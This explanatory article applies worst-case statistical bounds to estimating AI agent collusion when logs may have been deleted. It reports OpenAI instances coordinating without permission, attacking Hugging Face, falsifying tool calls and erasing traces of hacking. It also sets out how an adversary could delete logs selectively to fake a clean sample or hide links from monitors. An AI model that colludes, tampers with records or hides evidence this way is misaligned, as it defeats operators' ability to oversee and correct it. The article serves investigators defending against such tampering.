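# Worst-case bounds on AI collusion estimates when an adversary deletes records

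## What is being estimated and what an adversary can delete

An AI collusion estimate is a figure for how many running copies of an AI model worked together without their operator's permission. Developers often run hundreds or thousands of copies of one model at a time. Each copy, called an instance, has its own task and log. When something goes wrong, an investigator reads the logs and counts the instances that coordinated, meaning they acted jointly through communication or a shared plan. Coordination is collusion only if the operator had not permitted it. The count is much harder to trust when some logs are missing and someone, possibly the instances themselves, may have deleted them on purpose.

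Investigators encountered this problem several times in 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an attack by OpenAI instances on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thought it unlikely that instances had materially altered the messages it read, but could not rule it out. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a German wiki, where a few pages cannot be recovered. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, a security firm found that OpenAI instances had tried to erase traces of their activity, but could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate.

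Economists and statisticians had already developed the mathematics for such cases to handle surveys with missing answers, in a field they call partial identification. Before using it, an investigator needs to settle which quantity is being estimated and what the adversary could delete.

### Four quantities

"How many instances coordinated?" can refer to any of four quantities. The first is a yes-or-no answer to whether any coordination occurred. The second is the share of instances involved, which is the number that coordinated with at least one other instance divided by the number that ran. The third is the share of pairs linked, which is the number of pairs that worked together divided by the number of possible pairs. The fourth is the volume of messages.

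The share of instances that coordinated and the share of pairs that did can differ greatly. Suppose 90 of 1,000 instances coordinated, or 9%. There are 499,500 possible pairs among the 1,000. If the 90 formed one group in which everyone dealt with everyone else, they account for 4,005 pairs, or 0.8% of the total. If they worked in separate twos, they account for only 45 pairs, or 0.009%. Message volume doesn't determine either share, since two instances passing files back and forth can produce more traffic than the other 88 together.

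The counts in the Hugging Face case are easy to confuse. METR counted over 70,000 messages and files, roughly 1,200 instances on the message board, and about 700 instances in the attack. Those 700 are 58% of the instances on the board but at most 7% of all instances in the evaluation, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands.

Deletion also affects the four differently. One surviving genuine exchange establishes that coordination occurred, however much else is missing, but no number of innocent surviving records can establish that it did not. The surviving messages give a minimum for the volume but no maximum. Estimated shares can be too high or too low, because a deleted log may have belonged to an instance that coordinated or to one that did not.

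Any count needs a rule for when a record shows coordination, and reasonable rules disagree. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion as a subset of instances coordinating to steer a shared task towards outcomes at odds with its intended objective. A language model scored the instances' conversations from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion, and a separate measure, based on actions, compared how far the suspected group fell short of its best attainable reward with how far everyone else did. In one experiment, the researchers gave two instances a private channel and no instruction to misuse it. The action measure moved in the pair's favour for 58% of the nineteen models, while the conversation score rose by a point or more for only 11%. The 58% is weak evidence of collusion on its own, since chance would push such a measure above zero about half the time. Still, the experiment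 shows that counting from messages and counting from actions can give different totals even with every record intact. The paper also reports the opposite mismatch, which it calls "collusion on paper", in which instances planned in text to collude but then often chose actions that were not collusive.

### A running example

In a hypothetical case, an operator's launch register lists 1,000 instances, and nobody has reason to doubt it. The investigator has 900 logs. Under a rule fixed in advance and applied without error, 90 of those logs show coordination and 810 do not. An adversary can either delete an instance's whole log or leave it alone, so each log counts as one record.

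The observed rate, q, is the share of surviving records that show coordination, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. The deleted share, δ, is the fraction of all original records that were deleted, here 100 out of 1,000, also 10%. The investigator wants to know the true rate, θ, which is the share of all 1,000 records that show coordination, including the 100 deleted ones. The surviving records can only narrow θ to a set of values called the identification region, which contains every true rate compatible with both those records and the investigator's assumptions.

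### What the adversary can do

*Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) provides a useful model of the adversary, although it is not about collusion. It studies a data provider who wants an analyst to draw the wrong conclusions about cause and effect. The provider can withhold true data but cannot alter it or add to it. The paper justifies this restriction on the practical grounds that if sensors sign their output cryptographically, the provider cannot forge the signature a false record would need, and so can only omit records. An adversary limited in this way is a deletion-only adversary.

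It matters whether the adversary can delete only whole logs or also parts of them. In the running example, it deletes whole logs, so each surviving log is complete and the investigator can classify it correctly. An adversary that can delete single entries or messages can remove every trace of coordination from a log and leave the rest, and the investigator then counts that log among the 810 innocent ones. It can also delete the entry in which an instance refused to join a plan and leave the entry in which the instance discussed it. Koyuncu and colleagues allow this kind of deletion, in which the adversary blanks out chosen values inside a record.

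The amount an adversary can delete may also be limited. Koyuncu and colleagues limit the average share of missing values because an analyst who sees too many gaps may reject the whole dataset. They also limit how far the false picture may differ from the true one, in case an auditor checks it against an independent source. With AI logs, the limit may come from other factors, such as copies stored out of the adversary's reach or how long it had before somebody cut off its access.

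An adversary who reads the records before choosing which to delete is far more dangerous than one who deletes blindly. *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies using Adversarial Missingness Attacks* (2024) considers an adversary who also has an approximation of the method the analyst will use to repair the gaps. The adversary can then choose deletions that make the repair produce the wrong answer. The same paper cites an earlier result in which an adversary did damage by selectively revealing true values that would otherwise have been missing at random. Recovering logs therefore does not by itself solve the problem if an interested party chose which ones to recover.

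The last feature is the adversary's aim. Instances that wanted to hide their coordination would delete the logs that show it. Someone who wanted the episode to look worse than it was, perhaps to shift blame onto the model, would delete logs that show no coordination, which would raise the observed rate. Koyuncu and colleagues also allow for an adversary who only wants to make the analyst's results less accurate, without aiming for a particular false conclusion. An investigator who does not know the aim has to allow for error in both directions.

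### Random loss, chosen loss and forgery

Logs also disappear by accident, and statisticians classify such losses by what they depend on. Data are missing completely at random when the loss is unrelated to the contents of the records. They are missing at random when the loss depends only on things the analyst can still see, and missing not at random when the loss may depend on the lost contents.

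If a disk failure had destroyed 100 of the 1,000 logs regardless of their contents, the remaining 900 would be a fair sample. The investigator could expect about 10 of the missing 100 to show coordination, and could report a 95% interval of roughly 94 to 106 instances in total.

A deliberate adversary can produce logs that look just the same. Koyuncu and colleagues describe how to do this with rejection sampling, a standard technique for turning draws from one distribution into draws from another. The adversary keeps each record with a probability proportional to how much more common such records are in the population it wants to fake than in the real one. Suppose that 190 of the 1,000 instances coordinated and the adversary wants the rate to look like 10%. It keeps all 810 logs from instances that did not coordinate and keeps each of the other 190 with probability 90/190, or about 47%, so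 on average 90 of them survive. No test on the remaining logs alone can distinguish them from a fair sample of a population in which 10% of instances coordinated.

An investigator cannot tell from the surviving records whether the others were lost at random. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), which studies HIV prevalence in Malawi, calls the assumption that data are missing at random untestable and often too strong in practice. The economist Charles Manski, in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), finds the assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, where every subject complies and the researchers lose track of nobody. Even when nobody intends to hide anything, losses can depend on what the records contain. The wiki that collusion.wiki examined keeps every edit longer than 64 characters, so its history is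 least reliable for short messages.

Forgery, unlike either kind of loss, can invalidate the minimum estimate. If the adversary can only delete records, the 90 logs that show coordination are genuine, so at least 90 instances coordinated. If it can also write or alter records, some of those 90 logs may be fabrications, and the true number could be lower. This is a real concern with AI instances, since METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls (the recorded commands that an instance runs) in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the cases it found were small tests, but it could not exclude subtler ones. An investigator who assumes deletion only should be able to name the safeguard, such as a signature or an independent copy, that protected the surviving logs from alteration.

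### Sampling error and identification error

Collusion estimates are subject to both sampling error and identification error. Sampling error comes from seeing a limited number of cases, and it shrinks as that number grows. Identification error is what would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. Manski traces the formal distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1949 and gives missing outcomes as a simple example of an identification problem. Collecting a larger sample doesn't solve it, because outcomes will be missing for some of the new cases too.

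In the running example, with 1,000 instances and random loss, the 95% margin on the true rate is about 0.6 of a percentage point either way. If every count were 100 times larger, with 100,000 instances, 90,000 surviving logs and 9,000 of those showing coordination, the margin would fall to about 0.06 of a point. If an adversary chose the missing logs, however, the larger counts would not narrow the range of possible rates. A tenth of the logs would still be unreadable, so the true rate could still lie anywhere in a range ten percentage points wide. Manski derives this width, equal to the missing share, from the law of total probability, and *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that nothing narrower follows without further information or assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) uses the field's usual name for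 such limits, "worst case bounds", because they rest on no assumptions about the missing data.

Most of this theory assumes an infinite population, but an investigator has a finite list of instances. Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, work out the finite case. Their identified set contains every value consistent with the data and the assumptions. One of their examples is an experiment on six units with outcomes between 0 and 1, where the experimenter observes each unit's outcome either with the treatment or without it, never both. Filling in the unseen outcomes with the zeros and ones that make the average treatment effect smallest, and then largest, gives a range from −1/6 to 5/6. Knowing that the experimenter assigned the treatment at random does not narrow that range, because random assignment makes lopsided groups improbable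 but not impossible.

The same holds for deleted logs. If 190 of the 1,000 instances coordinated and a random process removed 100 logs, the chance that all 100 came from those 190 is less than one in 10<sup>80</sup>. An investigator with good reason to believe the loss was random can ignore that possibility, but an adversary who reads the logs can choose to delete only those of coordinating instances.

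### Why an uncapped deleted share leaves no upper limit

So far the launch register has said how many logs are missing. Without it, the investigator has 900 logs and no idea whether 1,000 instances ran or 100,000. Suppose that every deleted log showed coordination. The true rate is then 90 plus the number of deleted logs, divided by 900 plus the same number, and it climbs as the number grows:

| Deleted logs, all showing coordination | Instances that ran | Deleted share (δ) | True rate (θ) |
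|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 19% |
| 900 | 1,800 | 50% | 55% |
| 8,100 | 9,000 | 90% | 91% |
| 80,100 | 81,000 | 98.9% | 99% |

The true rate cannot reach 100%, because 810 of the 900 surviving logs come from instances that did not coordinate. But it could exceed any limit below 100% if the adversary deleted enough logs from instances that did coordinate, and the surviving logs would look the same. If the adversary had instead deleted 8,100 logs from instances that did not coordinate, the true rate would be 90 out of 9,000, or 1%, and more such deletions could bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

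An upper limit therefore requires a cap on the deleted share, which is the largest δ the investigator is willing to allow for. This cap must come from a source other than the surviving logs. In the example, it comes from the register. If the adversary could also remove lines from the register, the investigator would have only the 900 logs and no cap.

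## Bounds that assume nothing about the deleted records

An investigator with a register of every instance can put lower and upper bounds on the true rate without assuming anything about what the deleted logs contained. The same calculation gives the largest share of logs that could be deleted with a particular conclusion still supported.

### The basic range

Survivors make up a share 1−δ of all the original records, and a fraction q of them show coordination. Deleted records make up the remaining share δ, and some unknown fraction of them, m, showed coordination too. The true rate is the average of the two fractions, weighted by the size of each group:

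θ = (1−δ)q + δm

This is the law of total probability, which is also where Manski begins. The investigator knows δ from the register and q from the logs. The surviving logs contain no information about m, but m is a fraction and so must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives the two limits:

(1−δ)q ≤ θ ≤ (1−δ)q + δ

The limits differ by δ, whatever the value of q. In the running example, the lower limit is 0.9 × 10%, or 9%, the 90 incriminating logs as a share of all 1,000. Adding the deleted 10% gives an upper limit of 19%, so between 90 and 190 instances coordinated.

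The observed rate of 10% is close to the bottom of this range. The true rate is one percentage point lower if none of the deleted logs showed coordination, and nine points higher if all of them did. When few surviving logs show coordination, deletion can lower the observed rate much more than it can raise it.

An investigator who has to report a single figure can therefore do better than the observed rate by reporting the midpoint of the range. Dominitz and Manski (2024) recommend this in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* because the midpoint has the smallest worst-case error. Here the midpoint is 14%, which can be wrong by at most 5 points, while the observed rate could be wrong by 9.

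### Why nobody can narrow it without more information

Economists call a range sharp when every value inside it, and no value outside it, is compatible with the evidence and the assumptions. The range of 9% to 19% is sharp because any total from 90 to 190 coordinating instances could have left the same logs. If the total were 140, for example, the adversary could have deleted the logs of 50 instances that coordinated and 50 that did not, leaving the 90 incriminating logs and 810 innocent ones that were observed. No analysis of the surviving logs can therefore rule out any of the 101 possible totals.

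*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* proves the general result in much the same way, by giving every missing case the lowest possible value and then the highest. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* instead derives it from the probability that each kind of record survived. In the history with 140 coordinating instances, about 64% of incriminating logs and 94% of innocent ones survived. Any pair of survival probabilities is possible if the reconstructed totals add up to 1,000. Using linear programming to find the smallest and largest true rates across all such pairs gives the same two limits.

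The register may also list each instance's task or server, which would let an investigator weight the surviving logs to match the full list, as pollsters weight responses by age and education. Dominitz and Manski show that weighting cannot narrow the range when nothing is known about the missing cases. A pollster who hears from too few young voters can count each one more heavily, but the young voters who did not respond may prefer a different candidate from those who did. Likewise, an investigator may learn that most of the deleted logs came from one server without learning what they contained.

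### Scores and message counts

Some investigators grade logs instead of sorting them into two groups, as Nakamura and colleagues did with their score from 0 to 5. The range of possible average scores is then as wide as the deleted share multiplied by the length of the scale. If 10% of the logs are deleted, the range on that scale is half a point wide.

A deleted log could have held any number of messages, so the average number per instance has no upper limit, but the median does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 logs were deleted, and the median is defined as the 500th count in order from fewest messages to most. If the deleted logs were all shorter than the survivors, the median is the 400th of the 900 surviving counts, and if they were all longer, it is the 500th. The median therefore lies between roughly the 44th and 56th percentiles of the surviving logs. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*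 gives formulas for such limits at any percentile, and for the median both limits exist as long as fewer than half the logs are missing.

An investigator who reports several ranges at once should warn readers that some combinations of values are impossible. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 logs survive, of which 810 show no coordination, 60 show minor coordination and 30 show serious coordination. The share of all instances with no coordination lies between 81% and 91%, and the share with none or minor coordination lies between 87% and 97%. Each range is sharp by itself. But the first share cannot be 91% while the second is 92%, because only 1% of instances would then have shown minor coordination, and the surviving logs already show it in 6% of all instances. If the first share is 91%, every deleted log showed no coordination, so the second share must be 97%.

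### A cap on the deleted share, and what the adversary wanted

Without a register, the investigator may have only a cap on the deleted share δ, taken from an outside source. As δ grows, the lower limit falls and the upper limit rises, so the range at the cap contains the ranges for all smaller values of δ. With an observed rate of 10% and a cap of 20%, the true rate lies between 8% and 28%. The width of this range equals the cap, even if the adversary deleted nothing.

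An adversary who can delete single entries from a log may leave some logs incomplete. If the investigator cannot show that 200 of the 810 innocent-looking logs are complete, those 200 count as unknown along with the 100 missing logs, and the upper limit rises from 19% to 39%. The lower limit also falls if deleting a refusal could have made an innocent log look incriminating.

Knowing what the adversary wanted can narrow the range. Suppose it deleted only incriminating logs, and at most 10% of all logs. The true rate is then between the observed 10%, if it deleted nothing, and 19%, if it deleted the full 10%. If the register shows that exactly 10% of logs were deleted, the true rate under the same assumption is 19%.

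Assuming that only logs showing coordination were deleted is demanding, because an adversary in a hurry may delete in bulk and some logs may vanish by accident. An investigator could instead assume only that the deleted logs were at least as likely as the survivors to show coordination. With exactly 10% deleted, this also gives a range of 10% to 19%. The lower limit rises by only one percentage point, so in this example the investigator gains little from knowing that the adversary wanted to hide something. The opposite assumption narrows the range much more. If the adversary wanted to exaggerate coordination and deleted only innocent logs, with the same 10% cap, the true rate lies between 9% and 10%.

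### Limits on how far the deleted records differ

As a middle ground between assuming nothing and assuming random loss, an investigator can assume a limit on how much the deleted records differed from the surviving ones. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* describes this approach, called sensitivity analysis, as starting from assumptions that give a single answer and then relaxing the most doubtful ones.

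One way to set the limit uses odds, the number of logs that show coordination divided by the number that do not. Among the surviving logs, the odds are 90 to 810, or 1 to 9. If the odds among the deleted logs were at most three times as high, they were at most 1 to 3, so at most 25% of the deleted logs showed coordination. The upper limit for the true rate is then 9% + 0.1 × 25%, or 11.5%. In general, if the odds were at most Γ times as high, the largest possible m is Γq / (1 − q + Γq).

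The ranges below, calculated for the running example, allow the odds to differ by the given factor in either direction.

| Largest factor (Γ) | Highest rate among deleted logs | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as survivors) | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 25% | 9.4% to 11.5% |
| 10 | 53% | 9.1% to 14.3% |
| 100 | 92% | 9.0% to 18.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 9% to 19% |

The factor also measures how selective the adversary was. If the true rate is 11.5%, then 115 instances coordinated, and the adversary deleted 25 of their logs and left 90. It also deleted 75 innocent logs and left 810. The odds of deletion were therefore exactly three times as high for an incriminating log as for an innocent one. A factor of 3 might be reasonable for an adversary who wiped whole directories without looking inside them. It would be hard to defend for one who could read the logs, since deleting only incriminating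 logs would make the odds ratio infinite.

Dominitz and Manski set their limits in percentage points. A limit of 15 points would give the same upper end of 11.5%, because 15 points above the observed rate is 25%. But it would also allow a rate as low as −5% among the deleted logs, which the investigator would have to replace with zero. Limits on the odds avoid this problem, because any positive odds correspond to a rate between 0 and 100%.

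Comparisons between groups can also narrow the range. Manski gives a medical example in which three clinicians' records limit the probability of survival to 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If the probability is the same for all three clinicians' patients, it must lie between 50% and 60%, where the ranges overlap.

The same reasoning could apply to servers. Suppose the operator randomly assigned 500 of the 1,000 instances to each of two servers, and 45 surviving logs on each show coordination. If the first server lost 10 logs and the second lost 90, the coordination rate is between 9% and 11% on the first and between 9% and 27% on the second, so a common rate would have to lie between 9% and 11%. But random assignment makes the rates only roughly equal. The assumption fails if the second server hosted a message board that drew its instances into a joint plan, which could also be why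 so many of its logs are missing.

Another approach uses an outside measurement that exists even for missing cases. In experiments with real customer-service conversations, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* used language models to judge each customer's satisfaction, including customers who left no rating. The resulting ranges were about 89% narrower than those computed without these measurements. The measurements did not have to be accurate, but the method assumes that, among customers with the same true rating and the same recorded characteristics, the model's judgement is unrelated to whether they left a rating. An adversary could easily violate the equivalent assumption for logs by deleting the coordinating logs that a monitor would be most likely to flag. Deletion would then depend on the monitor's judgement even among instances that all coordinated.

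### Breakdown shares

An investigator often needs to know only whether the true rate is above or below some threshold. The breakdown share is the smallest deleted share at which such a conclusion no longer follows from the surviving records.

Take the conclusion that fewer than half of the instances coordinated, when the observed rate is 10%. It fails once the upper limit, (1−δ)q + δ, reaches one half. For any threshold t above q, this happens at

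δ = (t − q) / (1 − q)

which here is 0.4 / 0.9, or 44.4%. With 900 surviving logs, the adversary would have had to delete 720 others, all incriminating. Then 810 of 1,620 instances coordinated, which is exactly half.

Now suppose that the observed rate is 60% and the conclusion is that more than half coordinated. This one fails when the lower limit, (1−δ)q, falls to one half. For a threshold below q, the breakdown share is

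δ = 1 − t/q

or 1 − 0.5/0.6, which is 16.7%. If 540 of 900 surviving logs show coordination, 180 deleted innocent logs would be enough, since 540 is half of 1,080.

A conclusion close to the observed rate fails at a much smaller share of missing logs. In the running example, the upper limit is 19%, so the investigator can say that fewer than one in five instances coordinated. The breakdown share for that claim is 11.1%, and 13 more missing logs would be enough to overturn it. An odds limit can let a conclusion hold with many more logs missing. If the odds of coordination were at most three times higher among deleted logs than among surviving ones, at most a quarter of the deleted logs showed coordination. The claim that fewer than half of all instances coordinated then holds however many logs are missing, as it does for any factor up to 9.

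Horowitz and Manski's *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* relates bounds for data that contain errors to an older statistical idea, the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. An adversary who can add or replace records introduces such errors, and is harder to guard against than one who can only delete records.

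Claims about whether any coordination occurred are the extreme cases. For "some instances coordinated", the threshold is zero, so the second formula gives a breakdown share of 100% whenever the observed rate is above zero. The claim "no instances coordinated" requires an observed rate of zero, which makes the upper limit δ. Its breakdown share is zero, so the claim is no longer guaranteed if any records were deleted.

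If coordination leaves traces in both partners' logs and the adversary deletes only whole logs, the adversary must delete at least two logs to prevent a finding of no coordination. If only one log is missing, any coordination by that instance would still appear in its partner's log. If two are missing, those two instances could have coordinated with each other. An investigator who finds 900 clean logs out of 1,000, with the other 100 missing, can therefore report that at most 10% of instances coordinated, but not that none did.

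### Adding sampling error

So far the investigator has read every surviving log, which may be impractical after a large run. Suppose 100,000 instances ran and 90,000 logs survive. The investigator reads 900 of the surviving logs, chosen at random, and 90 show coordination. The estimated range is again 9% to 19%, but both ends now have sampling error. The standard error of each end, which measures the typical size of that error, is 0.9 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 900), or 0.9 of a percentage point.

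A conventional 95% interval extends each end of the range by 1.96 standard errors and runs from 7.2% to 20.8%. Such an interval contains the whole range in 95% of repeated samples. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, noticed that an interval can be shorter if it needs to contain only the true rate. When the range is wide compared with the sampling error, the true rate can be close to only one end of it. If the true rate is 19%, an error in estimating the lower end hardly affects whether the interval contains the true rate. The investigator can therefore allow the full 5% risk of error at each end, which reduces the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.645 and gives an interval from 7.5% to 20.5%. Stoye (2007) notes in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* that a 90% interval for the range is a 95% interval for the true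 value.

This shortcut fails when very few records are missing. An investigator might read 900 logs and find 90 that show coordination. If the investigator knows that none are missing, the ordinary 95% interval is 3.9 percentage points wide. If 0.1% are missing, the smaller multiplier gives an interval only 3.4 points wide, as if losing records made the estimate more precise. The interval is too narrow because the two ends of the range are now so close together that sampling error can make it miss the true rate on either side, and its real coverage falls towards 90%.

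Imbens and Manski correct this with a multiplier C that depends on how wide the range is compared with the standard error, s. It solves

Φ(C + δ/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With nothing missing, C is 1.96. With 0.1% missing it is about 1.91, and the interval is 3.9 points wide again. With 10% missing, δ is about 11 times the standard error and C is 1.645 to three decimal places.

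Stoye later found that the most general version of their proof implicitly assumes an unusually precise estimate of the range's width when the range is very narrow. Many applications don't meet this condition. It holds for missing data, because a sample from a population with nothing missing will also have nothing missing. An investigator who knows the deleted share from a register does not have to estimate the width.

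The interval from 7.5% to 20.5% is 13 points wide, and reading all 90,000 surviving logs would remove only about three of them.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, argues that researchers should first find the range of answers the data allow without assumptions about the missing part, then add assumptions and see how the range shrinks. People who disagree about the assumptions can still agree on the first range. An operator might insist that a disk failure destroyed the 100 logs, while an outside auditor suspects the instances of deleting them. Both have to accept that between 9% and 19% of instances coordinated.

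The operator and the auditor would each give a much more precise answer than these bounds. The operator, who assumes the logs were lost at random, would estimate 10%, while the auditor would estimate 19% if they believed every deleted log was incriminating. Manski calls such contradictory predictions "dueling certitudes". The surviving logs cannot settle the dispute, but they can rule out some claims about the true rate, such as a claim that a quarter of the instances coordinated, which exceeds the upper limit of 19%.

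Manski's law of decreasing credibility states that the stronger the assumptions a conclusion depends on, the less reason there is to believe it. In the running example, narrowing the range from 9%–19% to 9.4%–11.5% requires an assumption about how selectively the adversary deleted records, and the narrower range deserves no more confidence than that assumption. The law is not a method for choosing assumptions or measuring their credibility.

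The usual complaint is that the assumption-free range is too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they often gave very conservative results. In *Statistical Problems of the Kinsey Report* (1954), a review of Alfred Kinsey's survey of male sexual behaviour for a committee of the American Statistical Association, Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested calculating the largest error that nonresponse could cause. Manski recounts that in 1977 Cochran judged the resulting figures too large to be useful. The 1954 review had not rejected the approach as too conservative.

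Modern polling shows how large they can be. Dominitz and Manski examined a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, in which 1,532 registered voters responded out of more than 113,000 whom the pollsters had called, or about 1.4%. Among responders who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Without assumptions about the people who did not respond, the midpoint estimate is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. (This margin is the square root of the largest possible mean squared error, a measure that combines bias and sampling error, so it is not a 95% interval.)

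Modest assumptions narrow the margin considerably. If Trump's support among people who did not respond was between 30% and 70%, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If his support among them was between 0 and 10 points lower than among responders, the estimate is 49.5% with a margin of 5.1 points. Almost all of this precision comes from the assumption, because 98.6% of the people called did not respond.

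These bounds are also weak for comparisons, even when few records are missing. Suppose an operator is missing a tenth of the logs from each of two versions of a model and observes coordination rates of 10% and 15% in the rest. The true rates lie between 9% and 19% for the first version and between 13.5% and 23.5% for the second. The second version's rate could be 14.5 points higher or 5.5 points lower, so the operator cannot tell which version coordinated more. *A First Course in Causal Inference* makes a similar objection, that assumption-free bounds on a treatment's effect often include zero.

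Manski replies that researchers with a wide range should accept that they cannot draw conclusions as strong as they would like. That is persuasive as a point about honesty. The poll's margin of 2.5 points, for example, was small because it left out the main source of possible error. But an operator still has to decide what to do, and needs more than a range to make that decision.

Manski addresses that problem with minimax regret, a rule that selects the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best available action is smallest. Suppose an operator would shut down a shared workspace if more than 15% of instances had coordinated, and that the harm from a wrong decision is proportional to the gap between the true rate and 15%. If the range is 9% to 19%, leaving the workspace open could be wrong by at most 4 points and shutting it down by at most 6, so an operator following the rule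 would leave it open. If wrongly leaving it open did twice as much harm per point, the comparison would be 8 against 6, and the operator would shut it down. Neither decision requires an assumption about what the deleted logs contained.

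## Bounds for pairs and groups of instances

Each instance in the running example belongs to 999 pairs, so an adversary that deletes one log can hide up to 999 links. This makes coordination between instances harder to bound than a trait that each instance has on its own. If an investigator needs both logs to establish that two instances worked together, the 900 surviving logs cover 404,550 of the 499,500 pairs. The investigator cannot check the other 94,950 pairs, or 19%, although only 10% of the logs are missing.

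When a share δ of the logs is missing, the share of possible pairs missing at least one member's log is about 1 − (1−δ)². This is almost 2δ when δ is small, and it reaches 51% when δ is 30%. The share increases with group size. When 10% of the logs are missing, it is 27% for groups of three and 65% for groups of ten.

### The running example in pairs

The calculation for pairs is the same as for single instances. Suppose that the 90 instances with incriminating logs all worked together. Their 4,005 linked pairs, 0.8% of the total, give the lower limit. If every unseen pair also worked together, the share would be (4,005 + 94,950) / 499,500, or 19.8%. Had the 100 logs vanished at random, the investigator could have used the rate among visible pairs, which is 0.99%. A fully linked group of 100 would produce about the same rate.

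At the upper limit, every deleted instance worked with all 999 others, including the 810 whose surviving logs look innocent. This is possible because deleting one instance's log can also hide another instance's involvement. Suppose the instances passed files through a shared folder, and each log records what its own instance wrote or read but not who else used the file. An investigator can find a link by matching two logs, but if one is gone, the other looks like ordinary work. A single deleted instance could then have worked with all the others, so the share of instances involved could be as high as 100%. The earlier limit of 19% holds only if each log is enough to classify its own instance.

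An investigator could narrow the range for pairs by assuming that all coordination took place within one group whose members all worked with one another. None of the 810 could have belonged to this group, because their logs would then match those of the 90. The group would have at most 190 members, who form 17,955 pairs, so the upper limit would fall from 19.8% to 3.6%.

Assuming that there was only one group reduces credibility only slightly. Even with several separate groups, each fully linked, there could be at most 17,955 linked pairs, because adding all 100 deleted instances to the group of 90 creates more pairs than any other arrangement. The assumption that any two instances with a common partner also worked with each other is hard to defend. It fails, for example, if a coordinator directs 50 instances that never contact one another. An investigator might find a counterexample in the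 surviving logs but could not use them to confirm the assumption for the deleted instances. An adversary who expects the investigator to rely on this assumption could also delete the coordinator's log.

Outside evidence, such as an operator's cap on the number of messages each instance could send, is more likely to support a limit on how many partners an instance could have had. If no instance could have worked with more than 89 others, the 100 deleted instances add at most 8,900 links, and the upper limit is 2.6%. The limit can't be inferred from the 89 partners that each of the 90 had in the surviving records, because the adversary may have deleted the instances with the most partners.

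### Two recording rules

Some logs list the partners of the instance that kept them, so one surviving log is enough to establish a link. Chandrasekhar and Lewis (2008), in *Econometrics of Sampled Networks*, describe two kinds of survey that differ in whether one person's report is enough to record a tie. In the first, researchers ask a sample of people only about their ties to others in the sample, so both people must be sampled. In the second, respondents can name anyone on a full list of the population, so only one must be. If a share ψ of people is sampled at random, the first survey records about ψ² of all ties and the second about 1 − (1−ψ)². With 90% of people sampled, that is 81% against 99%.

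If each log in the running example listed its instance's partners, only pairs of two deleted instances would be unseen. There are 4,950 of these, about 1% of all pairs, so the share of linked pairs would lie between 0.8% and 1.8%. If the linked instances were also assumed to form a single fully linked group, the share would be known exactly, because any surviving member's log would list the whole group.

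Klusowski and Wu (2018), in *Counting Motifs with Graph Sampling*, compare how large a random sample each of the two rules requires. Suppose a network has s links, no node has more than d partners, and the researcher will accept a relative error of ε in the estimated number of links. Ignoring constants, a researcher who sees only links between sampled nodes must sample a share of nodes equal to the larger of 1/√(sε²) and d/(sε²), while one who sees every link of each sampled node needs only the smaller.

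The gap between the rules can be much wider when an adversary chooses the deletions. If a link shows only when both logs survive, the adversary has to delete at least one log from every linked pair to hide all coordination. The instances whose logs it deletes then form a vertex cover, a set of nodes that touches every link. If either log is enough to reveal a link, the adversary has to delete the log of every instance that coordinated. The table gives the smallest number of deletions for different arrangements of 100 coordinating instances.

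| Arrangement of the 100 instances | Linked pairs | Deletions if a link needs both logs | Deletions if either log reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hub with 99 partners | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 50 separate pairs | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Ten fully linked groups of ten | 450 | 90 | 100 |
| One fully linked group | 4,950 | 99 | 100 |

In the fully linked group, the adversary must delete all but one log to hide every link, because any two surviving logs would reveal the link between them. The hub is the worst case for an investigator who needs both logs to establish a link, because deleting the hub's log removes all evidence of 99 links. Losing a page from a shared message board can have a similar effect if that page holds the only evidence connecting everyone who posted on it, so even a few unrecoverable pages on the German wiki matter for counts of pairs.

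Finding the smallest vertex cover is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection, because a simple procedure lets an adversary hide every link with at most twice the minimum number of deletions. The adversary picks any visible link, deletes the logs of both instances, and repeats until no links remain. An investigator can use the same procedure to judge whether an adversary could have hidden a suspected pattern of coordination. The links it picks have no instances in common, so hiding them takes at least one deletion each.

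Logs that list partners help only if the adversary has to delete each log whole. If it can delete single entries, it can delete one partner's log and remove that partner's name from the surviving logs, so no record of the link remains.

### How deletion splits a group

An investigator may also want to know the size of the largest group, where instances belong to the same group if a chain of links connects them. Suppose the 90 incriminating logs fall into three groups of 30, with no visible links between the groups. If detecting a link requires the logs of both instances, a single instance whose log was deleted could have worked with a member of each group, joining all three into a group of 91.

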